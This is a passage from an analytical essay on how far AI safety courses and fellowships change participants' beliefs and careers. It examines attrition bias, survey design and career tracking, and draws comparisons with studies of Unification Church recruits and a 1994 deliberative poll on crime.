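| AGI Safety Fundamentals: less concerned | 5% | 2% | 53% |
| Machine Learning Safety Scholars: safety more important | 70% | 42% | 82% |
| Machine Learning Safety Scholars: safety less important | 2% | 1% | 40% |

Woodside acknowledged that his sample was biased towards graduates. Early leavers missed most of the safety material, so a figure near the bottom of the range is the more realistic estimate of how many of the 104 students the programme actually persuaded. The survey provides almost no evidence of how many it would have persuaded if everybody had stayed. For example, if the leavers had stayed and been half as likely as graduates to come away thinking safety more important, the figure for all 104 would be 56 per cent.

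The wording also relies on memory, since students had to judge for themselves whether and how the programme had changed their opinions. Two thirds of the graduates had already read a book on AI safety, so some of the 18 who reported no change may have believed before they applied that the problem could not be more important.

Woodside also asked graduates about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. He asked only at the end, so a high average could reflect what the programme taught, who applied, or who stayed. Graduates who put the risk above 50 per cent did not differ significantly from the others in class year or region. Gender, class year and region also did not predict who said the programme had made safety seem more important. With 63 people, he could have detected only large differences.

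Some graduates finished the course less interested in doing safety research, although only one came to think the problem was less important. This didn't trouble Woodside, because many students had joined to find out whether the work suited them. A survey of career plans can therefore miss people whom a course has persuaded of the danger.

### Two averages from partly different people

Lucy and Josh surveyed participants in UBC's introductory course twice, so their results didn't depend on memory. In autumn 2024, after the first and seventh meetings, participants anonymously rated their agreement with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Of the 32 people accepted into the course, 22 answered the first survey, with an average of 3.41, and 16 answered the second, with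 an average of 3.69.

The rise of 0.28 could come entirely from people leaving. The first 22 answers total 75 points and the last 16 total 59. If the last 16 people were all among the original 22 and none had changed their answer, the six who left accounted for the remaining 16 points, an average of about 2.7, which is slightly below the midpoint of the scale.

The medians limit how this explanation could be true. The median was 3.5 both times. On a five-point scale, that means exactly half the respondents chose 4 or 5 at the first meeting (11 of 22) and at the last (8 of 16). If nobody changed their answer, three of the missing six must have chosen 4 or 5. Those three would account for at least 12 of the 16 points, leaving at most four for the other three people, at least two of whom must have strongly disagreed. The course could have lost three people who planned a safety career and three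 who were firmly against one, but a mixture of a few departures and a few small changes of mind seems more likely.

Unmatched answers can't show which of these happened. Even if the same 16 people answered both surveys, their average could have fallen by up to about 0.6 points or risen by up to about 0.9, based on the published figures. If some of the 16 had missed the first survey, the range would be wider. Participants could have written the same invented codeword on both forms, which would have allowed their answers to be matched while keeping them anonymous.

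The UBC answers do show that people with no plans for a safety career kept attending. Half of those who answered at the last meeting did not agree that they intended to pursue one. Some of them may have been very worried about AI and still wanted to do something else, so this is only weak evidence that people unpersuaded by the argument stayed.

The first survey also came after the opening session, so the surveys could not measure that session's effect. The small rise matched Josh's impression as a facilitator, but he forgot to repeat the survey in the second term.

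### Telling the organiser what she wants to hear

A participant who has eaten the organiser's dinners for seven weeks may want to give her a good result. Anonymity protects him from awkwardness, but he may still answer out of kindness. In all three courses, the people collecting the answers had openly hoped to interest participants in AI safety, so participants could easily have guessed which answers would please them.

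*Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness* describes a university teacher who was especially open about trying to convince his students that AI was going to kill everybody. He spent three sessions on this with each of two undergraduate classes and surveyed them before and after. The students moved significantly towards expecting AI to have a larger and worse impact. Attrition was probably a small problem, since undergraduates seldom abandon a class within three sessions. But the students may have given the answers they thought their teacher wanted, as students are used to doing. One critic reproduced the teacher's summary with the word for the threat left blank, as if any noun would do, and called the result "less than surprising".

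People asked the same question before and after reading an argument for AI risk do not always report more concern the second time, so the wish to please is not always strong. In the first of AI Impacts' four online polls, respondents were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. However, they were strangers filling in a form and had less reason to be polite than someone who has met a facilitator every week.

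AI Impacts also showed some respondents a control text in place of a real argument, which helps separate the effect of the argument from the effect of answering the same question twice. None of the three courses had a comparison group, although news about AI may change people's minds over a couple of months whether or not they are taking a course. UBC could have sent the same two surveys to the 26 of its 58 applicants it turned away that autumn, who would have read the same news.

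The choice of statements can also help. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 111 AI experts rated nine statements before and after a short reading. Some statements favoured concern and others opposed it, such as the claim that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so a respondent who agreed with everything to be agreeable would contradict themselves. The statements also separated the view that powerful AI is too distant to worry about from other objections. A researcher could therefore see which part of the argument had moved people, which a single rating of concern or career intent can't show.

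### Recent surveys, and one that matched individuals

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 have not filled the gap for introductory courses. Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, reports feedback only from the end of the course. Some students said their overall position had not changed radically but that they felt better informed. Others had come to distinguish speculative worries from concrete technical problems, and several wanted more encouragement to challenge contested claims. This feedback comes from a form that 21 of 69 students answered. Because 48 students did not answer, the share of the whole class that held any given view could fall anywhere in a range about 70 percentage points wide.

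Some before-and-after answers exist but are not public. The organisers of Alignment Jam, a series of research hackathons, offered in a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* to privately share participants' views on AI safety from before and after the first two events.

The best recent example of a survey without attrition comes from ARENA, a London programme that teaches machine learning skills to people already committed to working on technical AI safety. In January and February 2026, all 29 participants answered surveys at the start and the end. Their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and the most common answer moved from 8 to 9. Because everyone answered both surveys, the composition effect is zero and the rise of 0.4 is the average of the participants' own changes, even without matching each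 person's two forms. ARENA reported a similar rise, from 7.9 to 8.4, for an earlier round in 2025.

ARENA did not publish individual changes, so these averages could hide a few people who became less confident. The averages are also weak evidence about sceptics, because ARENA advertised mainly to people familiar with AI safety, received about 370 applications for 30 places, and chose applicants partly on how likely they were to work in the field.

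At the end of its course, ARENA asked participants how accurately they had rated their own knowledge five weeks earlier. Roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated it, underestimated it and got it right. If the same holds for beliefs, asking people to recall their starting views need not bias the average up or down. That gives slightly more reason to trust the 2021 survey of AGI Safety Fundamentals, although people may find it easier to judge what they knew than what they believed.

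*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the largest matched survey, which covered the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

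Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. Kestin and Soares compared each person's two answers, so the rise doesn't come from a change in who answered. They acknowledge that some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness to a speaker who had just argued for a high number. They took the audience's growing confidence in its estimates as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but an hour with a persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not they had good reason to be.

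The audience was unusually worried before Soares spoke. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, their median estimate was 5 per cent. In the matched audience, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. These surveys are from different years and populations, but a gap this large suggests that the event's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put off many people who were less worried.

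Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The two groups had started with similar estimates, so hearing the same arguments together left them further apart. The share of people who put the risk below 40 per cent fell from 43 to 35 per cent, so a substantial minority of relative sceptics remained at the end.

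Familiarity and concern were not linked before the talk, but *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found a link among machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022. Those who had thought more about human-level AI were more likely to see a serious risk. Thinking about the subject may have persuaded them, or those who found it unconvincing may have stopped thinking about it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

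Kestin and Soares also found that a person's first estimate did not significantly predict whether they would change it. If that held for courses, losing sceptics would raise the average belief of those who remained but would do little to exaggerate how far the course moved each person. Comparing completers' own first and last answers would then be a fair guide to the effect on everyone. However, 89 people at one talk are weak evidence about courses, and someone who walks out of a course in week three is reacting more strongly than any of them did.

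Another 40 people answered only before the talk. They were 31 per cent of the 129 who took the first survey, a loss comparable to the one in BlueDot's March 2024 reading phase. Some may have left early, but many probably just missed the second form, since 24 others answered only afterwards. Depending on how the 40 people's estimates changed, the share of the 129 who raised their estimate could be from 22 to 53 per cent, and the share who lowered it from 5 to 36 per cent.

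Kestin and Soares have the starting estimates of those 40 people but did not report them. Comparing them with the starting estimates of the other 89 would show whether doubters were more likely to stop answering. If the 40 had started 10 points lower on average than the 89, an organiser who compared everyone's first answers with the 89 people's last answers would have found a rise of about 9.5 points instead of 6.4. A third of that rise would have come from the 40 people no longer answering.

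## Career tracking of everyone admitted

An organiser can track what happens to dropouts without surveying them. She keeps the list of everyone she admitted, looks each person up online a year or two later, and divides the number working in AI safety by the number admitted. Dropouts stay in the total, including someone who quit because the readings seemed weak and now works at a bank. Someone who quit to take a safety job counts as a success, although a final survey would have missed her. Medical researchers follow a similar rule, called intention to treat, when they analyse every patient assigned to a drug, including those who stopped taking it.

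### The 2022 alignment course

BlueDot's founders tracked the careers of everyone admitted to the alignment course they ran in 2022. They received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Judging by the application forms and CVs, 18 of the 342 people were already working on AI safety. In 2024 BlueDot searched for each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts, sent out an alumni survey, and counted 123 people working roughly full time in the field. BlueDot gives this as 37 per cent, but 123 out of 342 is 36 per cent.

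The number working on AI safety therefore rose by 105. Most of these people were already heading there when they applied.

| Group | People | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety at application | 18 | 5% |
| Wanted to, had tentative plans, and were doing so by 2024 | 85 | 25% |
| Had expressed no interest in such a career, and were doing so by 2024 | 20 | 6% |
| Not found working on AI safety in 2024 | 219 | 64% |

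The 85 make up about four fifths of the gain. BlueDot argues the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. That may well be true, but they did not need the course to make them want the career. The 20 are the most likely to have been converted by the course. BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without it, although its closing summary credits the course with all 20.

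Even these 20 may not have changed their minds about AI. Some had planned a different career, and others had done no career planning. A student who already thought AI was dangerous but had never considered what to do about it would be counted among the 20. But applicants had a reason to exaggerate their interest, so a few of the 85 may have been undecided.

BlueDot did not publish how many of the other 219 people had also expressed no interest, though the application forms contain this information. If 80 people in the whole intake had expressed no interest, a quarter of them ended up in the field, but if 200 had, only a tenth did. The first result would suggest that the course is good at winning over people with other plans, and the second that it mostly serves people who have already decided.

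The tracked figure of 36 per cent is also much lower than the 68 per cent chance of a safety career that respondents in the 2021 round gave themselves on average. The survey covered different people and asked a different question, but an organiser who had only the survey would have expected a much higher figure.

### What a job count leaves out

A person's job is no better a guide to their beliefs than their career plan is. In a 2024 survey by MATS, a research fellowship, one former fellow was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had spent years applying for safety jobs that fitted their circumstances. Counting jobs could easily group both with people who had decided AI was harmless. An engineer may also take a safety job for the interesting problems or good pay, without believing AI is dangerous.

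The published figures don't show how many of BlueDot's 219 people rejected the argument and how many accepted it but couldn't get hired or preferred other work.

BlueDot also cannot divide the 342 into completers and leavers, because in 2022 it relied on facilitators to report attendance on a form, which they mostly ignored. If leavers had entered the field as often as completers, it would be hard to believe that most of them had left because they found the case weak. BlueDot now records attendance when participants log in to a session, so it could compare the two groups for later rounds.

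People who leave no trace online count as not working in the field. Some of them probably do work in it, so 36 per cent is likely an underestimate. The alumni survey could correct this only for those who answered it, and BlueDot does not state how many did.

The largest gap is that BlueDot did not look up similar people who had not taken the course. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the course and the follow-up, and some of the 105 might have moved into AI safety because of it rather than the course. The non-profit Kairos (2026) reports that applications to SPAR, one of its AI safety training programmes, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and that many applicants cited recent AI news as their reason for applying.

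### Rates that count only graduates

Most published career figures count only people who finished a programme. They can be much higher than 36 per cent, partly because they leave out people who were admitted but did not finish.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay (2025) compiled 647 profiles from nine fellowships and found that about 80 per cent of alumni were working in AI safety. Most of the fellowships were more advanced than an introductory course. Clay described the result as a rough indication, and when a reader later asked how he had defined working in AI safety, he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

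The main problem is how people got into the dataset, which a stricter definition would not solve. Clay could include only those who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Former fellows have good reason to list it if they now work in AI safety, but may leave it off if they have gone into banking. BlueDot's 342 people came from an admissions list, so their later careers could not affect who was included. If Clay's profiles covered half of all alumni, the true share in AI safety could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. His profiles also included some current fellows, who were presumably working on AI safety because their fellowship hadn't ended.

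Clay was somewhat reassured that MATS had reported a similar figure. In the MATS survey, 78 per cent of respondents were doing alignment work, including 29 per cent working independently. But only 46 per cent of alumni responded, so the share of all alumni doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36 to 90 per cent. Because both figures probably leave out the same kind of person, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

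BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". As *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out, BlueDot does not define an impactful role, give the number of graduates, or explain how it obtained the figure.

To see how such a rate relates to everyone admitted, imagine a course that admits 200 people. Of these, 120 graduate, and 30 of the graduates (25 per cent) get an impactful role. If none of the 80 leavers gets one, the rate among people admitted is 30 out of 200, or 15 per cent. If eight leavers do, it is 19 per cent. In general, where *R* is the share of the intake that graduates:

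**rate among admitted = *R* × rate among graduates + (1 − *R*) × rate among leavers**

The rates among graduates and among everyone admitted are equal only if leavers find impactful roles as often as graduates do. Selective attrition can also raise the graduates' rate without any more people finding such roles. Suppose another 40 people drop out of the invented course, none of whom would have found an impactful role. The rate among graduates rises from 25 to 38 per cent (30 out of 80), while the rate among people admitted does not change. If the original 25 per cent came from a survey that only half the graduates answered, the organiser would know of only 15 people with such roles, or 7.5 per cent of those admitted.

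BlueDot Impact's own totals suggest that the 25 per cent figure can't apply to everyone it has taught. It says it has trained more than 10,000 people, "with 100s now working on making AI go well". If "100s" means fewer than a thousand, that is under 10 per cent. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, a large part of a field that BlueDot puts at "a few thousand". The figures could still be consistent, because many of those trained may not have graduated, many finished too recently to have changed jobs, and an impactful role might be in biosecurity rather than AI.

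Kairos found about 80 people in full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes, but does not say how many people took part. Its SPAR programme alone expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round. Kairos had an AI agent search for everyone in its records, and staff then checked each apparent success by hand. This method is more promising than the figure, because it should now take little effort to look up a whole intake, including the people who left.

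A study of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, shows how much a result can depend on which people are counted. The camp's organisers commissioned it from the consultancy Arb Research, where Holton and Yagudin surveyed past participants and independently looked up 101 of them. Four of the 24 survey respondents (17 per cent) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If none of the non-respondents would have said the same, the figure is 4 out of 249, or 1.6 per cent.

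The independent search gave a result in between. Of the 101 people, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before, excluding work that came out of the camp. Holton and Yagudin removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction. They considered this 8 per cent the most reasonable estimate. It is close to BlueDot's 6 per cent, though the programmes and definitions differ.

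### Comparing participants with people who were turned away

Tracking everyone admitted can't show what they would have done without the course. Estimating that requires a comparison group, and none of the programmes audited for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* had published one. ML4Good, which runs short training courses and was not in the audit, replied that it would aim to include a comparison group for its next intake.

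Related programmes have tried this. One was Future Academy, a six-month programme in 2022-23 that introduced students and young professionals to effective altruism, including the risks from AI. Its organisers surveyed the 30 best applicants they had rejected, leaving out people already heavily involved in effective altruism, and offered each a $20 gift card. Fourteen replied. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports that 92 per cent of participants said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, as did 71 per cent of the rejected applicants who replied.

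Without the rejected applicants' figure, the programme would have seemed responsible for nearly all of these changes. Even the remaining gap of 21 points is uncertain. Four of the 25 people who started dropped out, and if none of them changed careers and the 92 per cent held for all 21 who stayed, the figure for everyone who started would be 77 per cent. The figure for all 30 rejected applicants could be anywhere from 33 to 87 per cent.

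A much larger study, *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), used public career profiles, so it did not depend on replies. It followed 2,141 people who had either taken part in one of four US public-sector fellowships or been rejected at the final stage of selection, and compared how the two groups' employment changed over time. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than the rejected finalists to have a government job, and a smaller gap lasted for at least eight years.

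Those fellowships clearly made a difference, but 57 per cent of the unsuccessful finalists also worked in government at some point afterwards. If AI safety applicants are similar, many of BlueDot's 85 would have reached the field anyway. A fellowship that places people in government jobs for a year or two is also likely to affect careers more than a few weeks of reading and discussion, so the 30-point effect is a poor guide to the effect of an introductory course.

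The most rigorous design assigns places at random. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes a trial of a nine-week online course for people who wanted to help animals. Of 321 applicants, the charity randomly chose 161 to invite and turned the rest away. Only 42 of those invited completed the course, but the analysis included everyone invited for whom the charity had usable data. Analysing only those 42 would have compared the keenest quarter of the invited applicants with everyone who was turned away.

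Attrition was still a problem, because more people in the control group than in the invited group did not answer the survey six months later. The charity therefore also looked people up on LinkedIn, between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied. It considered the results promising but acknowledged that its judgements were subjective and that most people would not yet have had time to act on new plans. Another organisation, Rethink Priorities, reanalysed the trial data using different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

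The survey also asked about attitudes. The charity was disappointed to find no effect on them, although the answers about career plans looked better for those invited. The charity suggested that people may already have had the right attitudes and lacked only a good plan. An AI safety course could similarly move people into the field without persuading anyone.

Organisers who want the strongest applicants tend to dislike randomising places, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* proposes an easier alternative that uses the scores programmes already give applications. Because these scores are imprecise, people just above and just below the cut-off are probably much alike. An organiser can look up both groups 18 months later and compare how many work full time on AI safety. The group above the cut-off would include those who were admitted but didn't finish.

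One objection is that many fellowships take only a few dozen people at a time, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Another came from someone who had worked with ML4Good and expected the best three participants on a course of 15 to often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A comparison at the cut-off would not cover those three. The audit's writer replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to get into the field unaided. MATS replied that it mainly aims to get people into the field faster, and the writer pointed out that the same comparison could measure how long people take to find a first job.

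Sample size is less of a problem for introductory courses, which admit more people. In 2022 BlueDot rejected 108 of its 450 applicants, and it could have looked them up the same way as the 342 it accepted.

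## Studies outside AI safety that measured beliefs before people left

In the 1970s, many parents in Britain and the United States feared that the Unification Church was brainwashing the young adults who came to its workshops. The Church was a new religion from Korea whose members believed its founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the brainwashing claim by following people from their first workshop onwards, including those who left.

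Barker's work is relevant here only for its method. The workshops were voluntary, presented an unusual case to newcomers and lost most of them. She showed that a researcher can study such a programme at every stage. The comparison is not evidence about whether the arguments for AI risk are sound.

### From a weekend workshop to membership

In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls spending about two years securing her own terms for the study, including independent funding and a full list of the Church's British members. During 1979 she followed over a thousand people who had signed up for one of the Church's residential workshops in or near London. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than five of every 100 people she followed were still members after that time.

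These figures are evidence against the belief that the Church's techniques were irresistible and irreversible. Still, getting even a few percent of attendees to give up their careers and sell flowers for a new religion is a large effect for a weekend workshop.

Barker (2018) explains in *The Unification Church* that outsiders got the wrong impression partly because they were more likely to count converts than defectors. When she said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, the chair of an anti-cult group protested that he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right, since so many of the people who joined later left.

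Barker knew what happened to far more people than had filled in her questionnaires. Field's catalogue entry for her data, in *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, lists 1,621 workshop applicants but only 217 attendees. Still, Barker wrote a separate paper about the people who did not join, *The Ones Who Got Away*. AI safety courses have given less attention to the people who leave them.

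### What distinguished the people who left

In a smaller American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), Galanter tested 104 potential converts at several points in a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops. After the first two days, 71 per cent left. Those who chose to continue felt closer to the group than the early leavers did, and accepted more of the Church's creed. The 9 per cent who eventually joined had no stronger beliefs than the people who dropped out later and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it.

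People who left in the first weekend therefore seem to have differed in belief from those who stayed, but people who left later do not. The evidence on later leavers is weak, because it comes from comparing about nine joiners with about 21 late dropouts, and a moderate difference in belief could easily go undetected in groups that small.

If AI safety courses follow the same pattern, an organiser who grouped all leavers together might miss it. Suppose unpersuaded people leave in the first two weeks, and a larger number of people leave later because of exams. The average leaver would then look only slightly more sceptical than the average completer, although nearly everyone who left early was a sceptic. BlueDot's published attendance figures for March 2024 omit most of the early weeks, when Galanter's result suggests unpersuaded people would leave.

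The gap in belief between stayers and leavers after the first weekend doesn't show how far apart they were on arrival. Some guests may have come already sympathetic, while the lectures may have convinced others. If the whole gap existed on arrival, the departures alone would have raised the group's average belief substantially. This composition effect equals the share of people who left multiplied by the gap in starting belief. With 71 per cent gone, each point of that gap would raise the average by 0.71 points. In BlueDot's March 2024 course, where 29 per cent missed the last reading session, a one-point gap between those who missed it and those who attended would raise the average by 0.29 points.

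Selective leaving cannot fully explain the Church's recruits, though. The Church taught that a new Messiah would be born in Korea between 1917 and 1930, and few Londoners can have believed that before they met a member. Almost all the recruits who believed it at the end must have changed their minds, so a committed new member was good evidence of conversion. A worried graduate of an AI safety course is much weaker evidence, because so many participants are already worried when they apply.

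The Church changed some people's minds, but it also lost at least nine guests for each one it kept. A survey of new members alone would have shown that nearly all of them accepted the teaching, but it would have been a very poor guide to the Church's effect on the average guest. The new members were probably also unusually receptive. Barker thinks the religious teaching itself attracted many of them, and that the movement offered something they felt, or could easily come to feel, was missing from their lives.

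An AI safety course could copy the most useful parts of these studies by listing everyone who attends and asking them about their beliefs repeatedly during the course. One question at the end of each weekly meeting would record what most people who dropped out believed shortly before they left.

The results themselves apply less well to AI safety courses. The workshops were residential, and The Spectator (1984), reviewing Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, observed that the hosts never left a guest alone. Joining could mean giving up a career and marrying a stranger chosen by Moon, while finishing a course takes a few hours a week. A guest who accepted the creed but didn't join is therefore more like a graduate who is convinced that AI is dangerous but keeps an unrelated job than like someone who drops out of the course.

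Asking people while they are still present also avoids two problems that Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, found in research on new religions generally. First, former members' accounts depended on how they had left. People whose families had paid someone to kidnap and "deprogramme" them condemned the movements much more harshly than people who had left on their own, and supporters of the brainwashing theory relied heavily on the deprogrammed group. Second, people's accounts of their own conversions became more selective over time. This is another reason to be careful with the 2021 survey of AGI Safety Fundamentals, which relied on memory.

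### A weekend of discussion about crime

A Deliberative Poll surveys a random sample of the public, invites them to a weekend of discussion, and repeats the survey at the end. It is meant to show what the public would think if people knew more about an issue and had thought harder about it. Fishkin and Luskin, who have run many of these polls, say that part of the procedure is comparing the initial views of people who attend with those of people who don't.

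The first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in April 1994, asked what to do about crime. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, reports that interviewers questioned 869 people, 74 per cent of those they tried to reach, and then invited them to the event. The organisers offered £50, a free weekend in a good hotel and the chance to appear on television, and they repeatedly telephoned those who were undecided about coming. 301 people came, or 35 per cent of those interviewed.

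Participants received a briefing booklet with the arguments for and against the main proposals. The organisers randomly assigned them to 20 small groups with trained moderators, so that most would hear a wider range of opinions than they did at home. Over the weekend, participants spent about five and a half hours in these groups and another five questioning experts and politicians.

The people who came and those who stayed away differed significantly on 14 of 102 questionnaire items. Chance alone would produce about five such differences. Nearly all 14 were small, and the main exceptions concerned knowledge. On five of eight factual questions about the law and politics, the people who came were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer. The two groups had very similar opinions about crime.

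Of the people interviewed for the poll, 35 per cent came to Manchester, and their opinions were much the same as those of the people who didn't come. The American workshops kept a similar share of their guests after the first weekend, 29 per cent, but the guests who stayed believed noticeably more than those who left. A course that loses two thirds of its intake may therefore have a large composition effect or almost none, and attendance figures alone would not show which.

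### How much minds changed in Manchester

Attenders' average answers changed significantly on 35 of 52 items about crime policy and related facts. For example, average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. These figures compare the same people before and after, so the changes don't come from differences in who answered.

If the organisers had instead compared everyone's first answers with the attenders' last ones, the error would usually have been small. Assuming that answers on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of about one point, a difference between attenders and absentees that was too small to be significant in groups of this size would be under about 0.14 points. Since 65 per cent stayed away, leaving them out would shift the average first answer by at most 65 per cent of that, or 0.09 points. The attenders' average answers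 moved by 0.35 points or more on ten of the five-point items, so real change on those items was probably several times larger than any effect of selection.

The attenders' better knowledge might also have biased the result because people who knew more at the end tended to change their opinions more. But someone who answered all seven factual questions in the final index correctly moved only 7 to 10 per cent of the scale further than someone who answered none correctly, and on one of the five main subjects there was no such link. A 10-percentage-point lead in knowledge would therefore account for at most about one per cent of the scale, compared with average shifts of 3 to 6 per cent. Luskin and colleagues expected the opposite bias, since people who already know the answers have less to learn.

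An average could also stay steady while many people changed their answers. Support for the death penalty averaged 3.80 before and 3.79 after, although 42 per cent of people changed their answer. Some of that was probably noise, because people who have not thought much about an issue often answer differently when asked twice. The 1994 poll had no control group to show how much was noise, and no way to rule out that the news had moved opinion. Several later polls questioned a separate random sample at about the time the event ended.

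### Whether discussion made people more alike

Luskin and colleagues combined most of the opinion questions into five scales from 0 to 1. The table gives the average and standard deviation on each, and the number of discussion groups in which members' opinions moved closer together.

| Support for | Average before | Average after | Spread before | Spread after | Groups that became more alike (of 20) |
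|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter punishment | 0.597 | 0.537 | 0.157 | 0.180 | 5 |
| Tackling social causes of crime | 0.787 | 0.835 | 0.176 | 0.136 | 17 |
| More police power and resources | 0.648 | 0.586 | 0.198 | 0.205 | 8 |
| Weaker protections for suspects | 0.445 | 0.406 | 0.169 | 0.173 | 11 |
| Reliance on self-protection | 0.696 | 0.662 | 0.162 | 0.171 | 12 |

On four of the five subjects, people disagreed slightly more after the weekend than before it. They disagreed less about social causes, such as parents spending too little time with their children. Support for tackling these was already high, so many people had little room to move further up the scale, which may partly explain the narrowing.

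Yudkowsky predicts that in the second stage of evaporative cooling, the people left in a group will talk each other into stronger views. In Manchester, groups that started on one side of the overall average moved further to that side in 51 cases out of 100, about what chance would give. People tended to move towards the rest of their group, but when Luskin and colleagues separated each person's starting opinion from the group's, the group's average had a significant effect on opinions about only two of the five topics.

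This is evidence that a couple of days of discussion need not make people agree. It is weaker evidence about a course whose sceptics have left, because the Manchester groups kept their dissenters. Their moderators also made sure that people heard competing arguments, which an introduction to AI safety may not do to the same extent. If a course's graduates were much more alike in their views than its intake, the Manchester result would be a reason to check who had left before attributing the difference to discussion.

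### What a weekend poll can tell an organiser about a course

People who missed the Manchester weekend had not heard its arguments, so the arguments could not have driven them away. Almost nobody left once it had begun, and the analyses of changing opinion include 298 or 299 of the 301 people who attended. The poll therefore measures selection in who turns up. In AI safety, the closest equivalent to the people who missed the weekend is the 55 applicants who never came to AIS Collab Germany's winter 2023 course. A participant who quits in week three is more like Galanter's early leavers. Courses also give people a chance to quit every week, and usually do not offer them £50 or a free hotel room to stay.

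The random sample is harder for AI safety courses to copy. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that these polls show what the whole public would think under good conditions, because the organisers drew the sample from a population that includes the people who did not take part. Volunteers for an AI safety course represent only people who volunteer for such courses.

Random invitations don't guarantee a representative audience either. *Understanding Participant Representativeness in Deliberative Events* says that attenders often differ in meaningful ways from the population they are meant to represent, and compares two ways of recruiting them to find out where the differences arise. In Manchester, a similar gap arose earlier, when about a quarter of the people the interviewers tried to reach never gave an interview. The interviewed sample closely matched official figures on age,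 sex and occupation, but nobody could compare its opinions about crime with those of the people who refused.

An organiser can still compare starting beliefs without a random sample if she questions everyone she admits, including people who never turn up. If AIS Collab Germany had done this, it could have compared the 55 people who never came with the 63 who did and, among those who came, the 33 who did not finish the course with the 30 who did.
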